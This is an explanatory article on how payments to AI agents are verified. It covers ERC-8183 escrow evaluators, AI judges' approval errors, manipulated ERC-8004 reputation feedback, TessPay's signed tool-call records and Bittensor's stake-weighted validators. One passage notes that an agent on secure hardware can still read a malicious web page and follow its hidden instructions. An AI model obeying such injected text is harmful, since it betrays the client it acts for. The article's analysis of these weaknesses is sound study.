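Crapis and colleagues settled on a single evaluator because many jobs need only someone to signal that the work is done. The client chooses the evaluator, who doesn't have to post a bond. In *SoK*, an October 2026 survey of agent payments, Sun, Xiong and colleagues point out that such an evaluator risks losing only future fees. For a new account, these may be worth almost nothing, so corrupting the evaluator can cost very little even when the escrow holds a large sum.

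A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread describes a job that is marked "Completed" and pays the provider even though the client receives nothing. No event on the blockchain records the harm. In the reverse case, a client acts as its own evaluator, which the standard permits, and rejects good work to recover the fee. The participant doesn't consider this a flaw in the standard, which does not specify who should check that the parties are independent. An earlier post raised the question of why a satisfied client cannot release the money itself. Clients can do so by naming themselves as evaluator, but the provider then has no protection.

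Unlike UMA's voters, an ERC-8183 evaluator cannot answer "unknown". Another post in the *ERC-8183* thread discusses an evaluator that recorded its confidence as "insufficient" and still marked the job completed.

An auditor who later checked the ledger might not be able to tell whether an approval was wrong. The standard accepts an ordinary link to the work without a hash of the linked file, so a good price comparison and a useless one can leave the same link and approval on the ledger.

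### Work that a contract can redo

Sun, Xiong and colleagues tested the ERC-8183 escrow on work with a single right answer. Each job was to compute a document's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code that changes if anyone alters the document. They ran four documents through ten scripted situations on a local copy of Ethereum's software, under three arrangements for deciding who gets paid.

| Who decides | Wrong work paid | Correct work paid | Paid after the deadline |
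|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's account | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| A checking program that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| A checking program that the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The first row shows that nothing in the escrow stops an evaluator's mistakes. The researchers scripted those mistakes, so the row does not estimate how often they happen. The evaluator had rejected or ignored the correct work that went unpaid. A checking program that recomputed the hash made false verdicts impossible, but an evaluator could still deny payment by never running it. Letting the provider start the program solved that problem.

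Approving a job by simply marking it as completed took 81,523 units of gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation. Checking a hash took 3 to 21 times as much, even though the longest document was only about 42 kilobytes. Rerunning a ten-hour programming task inside a contract would take far more gas.

The researchers also had eight AI models do eight hashing jobs each. All 64 attempts computed the right hash, but nine final answers were not in the required format, so a strict contract would have refunded the client. After a more tolerant program extracted the hashes from those nine, the escrow with provider-started checks paid for all 64, even when the evaluator stayed silent. It paid for none when the researchers substituted wrong hashes, whereas an evaluator's approval alone released the fee for all 64 wrong hashes.

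These results show that a contract can pay correctly for a hash. Few clients would hire an AI agent to compute one.

### Work that somebody has to judge

For work without a single right answer, the same survey tested AI judges on 120 answers to users' requests. People had already rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted the 48 answers rated 3 or 4 as good and the other 72 as weak. Fourteen models then scored the answers without seeing the human ratings. Four Qwen models show the range of results.

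| AI judge | Weak answers approved, of 72 | Good answers not approved, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The judges that approved fewer weak answers also rejected more good ones. The cost of these errors to a client would depend on how much of the submitted work is good. Of the 39 answers Qwen3.6 Plus approved, 16 (41%) were weak, partly because the sample contained many weak answers. If 90% of submissions were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 5% of payments would go to weak work, but more than half of the good submissions would still go unpaid.

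The human ratings are an imperfect standard, so some of the disagreements may not be errors. A rating of 2 or 3 can be a matter of taste, and a contract would normally set more specific requirements than "helpful".

GLM-5.3 gave no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, although nobody had scripted it to stay silent. In 38 of those cases, it reached its output limit before giving a verdict. In an ERC-8183 escrow, each of those 39 jobs would expire and the provider would get nothing.

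The researchers passed the decisions of all the judges and two small panels through the escrow, and the contract followed every one. They then reread the same outputs with a program that could find a score inside extra text, which turned 91 expired jobs into 67 payments and 24 rejections. The judges' decisions had not changed, and 40 of the 67 new payments were for weak answers.

### Choosing an agent by its record

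A client who cannot rely on the evaluator may prefer to hire an agent with a good record. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries for this purpose. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who reruns the work and can lose a deposit for a false report.

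For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
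| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged for a shared source of funds | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registered agents listed a service, and a listed service may not work. Most of the others were placeholders, incomplete entries or copies of a template. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are available for hire.

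The feedback is hard to interpret even when it is honest. Reviewers use the same number field for scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers, and an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so two scores of 90 and a revenue figure of $1,650 would average 610. A client can restrict the average to one label, but reviewers use the label "review" for both five-point and hundred-point scales.

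An agent's registered owner cannot rate it, but any other account can, including a second account belonging to the same person. The median fee for a feedback record ranged from 0.25 cents on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as probably coordinated if their accounts first received money from the same source. This method can overcount, because unrelated people may get their first coins from the same exchange. But in the largest groups, the reviewers also moved from agent to agent giving repetitive scores with the same labels, which is harder to explain by coincidence.

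On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402, a common agent-payment system, uses for digital dollars. A missing receipt does not prove that a reviewer never used the agent, because the reviewer may have used a free service or paid another way.

The standard's designers expected clients to choose which reviewers to trust instead of relying on the raw average, and expected outside services to calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues found that the services needed to assess reviewers had not yet appeared. They recommend tying feedback to a payment or task, using medians, and limiting the influence of reviewers with a common funder. A payment receipt would show that the reviewer was a customer, but a customer can still give a false review.

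The validation registry is the part of ERC-8004 that comes closest to verifying work, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the three main networks. Sun, Xiong and colleagues later tested the official registry software locally with eight records, and it accepted all of them, although seven had missing or wrong links to the task, output or payment. The software checks who may write an entry, but the client's own software has to check what the entry refers to.

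### What a signed record of tool calls proves

A payer could ask for evidence of what the agent did instead of relying on other clients' opinions. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes an escrow that releases the fee only after checking signed records of the agent's activity. The records come from TLSNotary, a protocol in which a third party joins the encrypted connection between an agent and a website so the agent can later prove what the website sent.

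TessPay collects these records for the instruction that assigned the task, the agent's calls to its language model, and its calls to outside tools. Validators check the records, the system stores a fingerprint of the full set on a blockchain, and the escrow releases the payment.

Suppose a client asks an agent to buy durable noise-cancelling headphones. The record can prove that a shop's website confirmed an order for a particular model at $180. This would be enough to release the fee if the client had asked only for a confirmed order of that model at that price. But as with a signed temperature reading, the client could still draw a false conclusion from an authentic record, because it would not prove that the headphones are durable, that the agent considered sensible alternatives or that the parcel arrived.

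For payments above $1,000, TessPay requires several notaries or proof that the agent ran on secure hardware. These measures make a forged record less likely but add no evidence about the headphones. Goenka and colleagues also present secure hardware as a defence against hidden instructions on web pages. Secure hardware can prove that the approved program ran, but that program can still read a malicious page and follow its instructions.

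The TessPay paper leaves the quality of the agent's output to future work, and suggests using a model to compare the output with the client's request. The escrow would then again be exposed to the errors of an AI judge. The paper assesses TessPay by reasoning through four attack scenarios and reports no completed jobs, so TessPay is a proposal for proving certain exchanges, with no record of paying correctly.

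### Bittensor's validators

Bittensor, a blockchain network, has paid AI providers on attestations for several years. It consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or storing data. Providers, called miners, do the work, and validators score it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examines a version in which 41% of each subnet's new TAO tokens went to miners, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's creator.

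A validator's influence depends on its stake, the TAO that it and its backers have locked up. For each miner, the network finds the highest score supported by at least half of the stake and cuts any higher score to that level. If three validators with equal stakes give a miner 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the limit is 0.9 and the average is 0.67. If the first validator instead holds 60% of the stake, the limit is 0.2, and the other two scores are cut to 0.2. Validators earn more when their scores stay close to this consensus, so Bittensor, like UMA, pays its attesters partly for agreeing.

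The limit protects miners against validators who hold a minority of the stake and inflate a rival's scores, but it gives control to anyone with a majority. Lui and Sun analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. That figure includes miners' wallets, which don't score anyone, and among validators alone the median was 66%. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

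Miners' rewards correlated only weakly with their performance scores, at about 0.1 to 0.3 in most subnets. At 0.3, performance accounts for about 9% of the variation in rewards. Miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stake, at 0.5 to 0.8. Validators' rewards had a correlation of about 0.5 with performance and 0.8 to 0.95 with stake.

Lui and Sun conclude that stake affects rewards more than quality does. The evidence for miners is less clear, because their "performance" is a trust score that also comes from validators. A weak correlation could mean that the network underpays good work or that the trust score measures it badly. The payment formula that Lui and Sun reproduce also gives no weight to a miner's own stake, so miners may have more stake because they earn more, rather than the reverse. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project. Their data end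 just before a major change to Bittensor's reward system, so the figures may no longer describe the network.

One proposal is to ignore any stake above the 88th percentile. In simulations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could respond by splitting its stake among several wallets, which simulations on past data do not account for.

Bittensor's own developers make their case with a subnet where validators measure work instead of giving an opinion of it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, whose authors include a member of the Opentensor Foundation, describe a system called Gauntlet. Anyone could join the training of a shared language model by submitting changes to its weights. A validator scored each change by how much it reduced the model's error:

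score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ).

Here θ is the model's current weights, Δ the proposed change, β a small step size and L the error on a random sample of training text. If the change lowers the error from 3.00 to 2.98, it scores 0.02. Validators also gave each contributor its own portion of the text and checked whether the contributor's change lowered the error more on that portion than on other text. A change copied from another contributor would usually show no such difference.

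Lidin and colleagues argue that paying for results is better than checking that everyone performed a prescribed calculation, because contributors can then use more data or find a better method. Their system, Gauntlet, paid contributors real tokens during a live run of 20,000 rounds that trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They describe the model as competitive per training step, but this comparison doesn't account for how long each step took or how much computing it used.

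The paper acknowledges that harmful behaviour could go undetected and that a contributor might submit a bad change before its score fell. The validator with the most stake also supplied the saved copies of the model and the list of contributors whose changes counted, so the run still depended on a single validator.

Gauntlet shows that a live network can pay for AI work that takes too much computation to repeat in a contract, provided validators can measure the result with little computation on data they choose. Validators have no such measure for a supplier comparison or a research report. Sun, Xiong and colleagues assessed whether an approval or payment reliably shows that the work met its requirements in 12 systems and standards, including ERC-8183, ERC-8004 and Bittensor. Seven, including those three, offered partial support that depended on further assumptions, such as an honest evaluator.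 The other five offered none, in several cases because they handle only payments and not the assessment of work.
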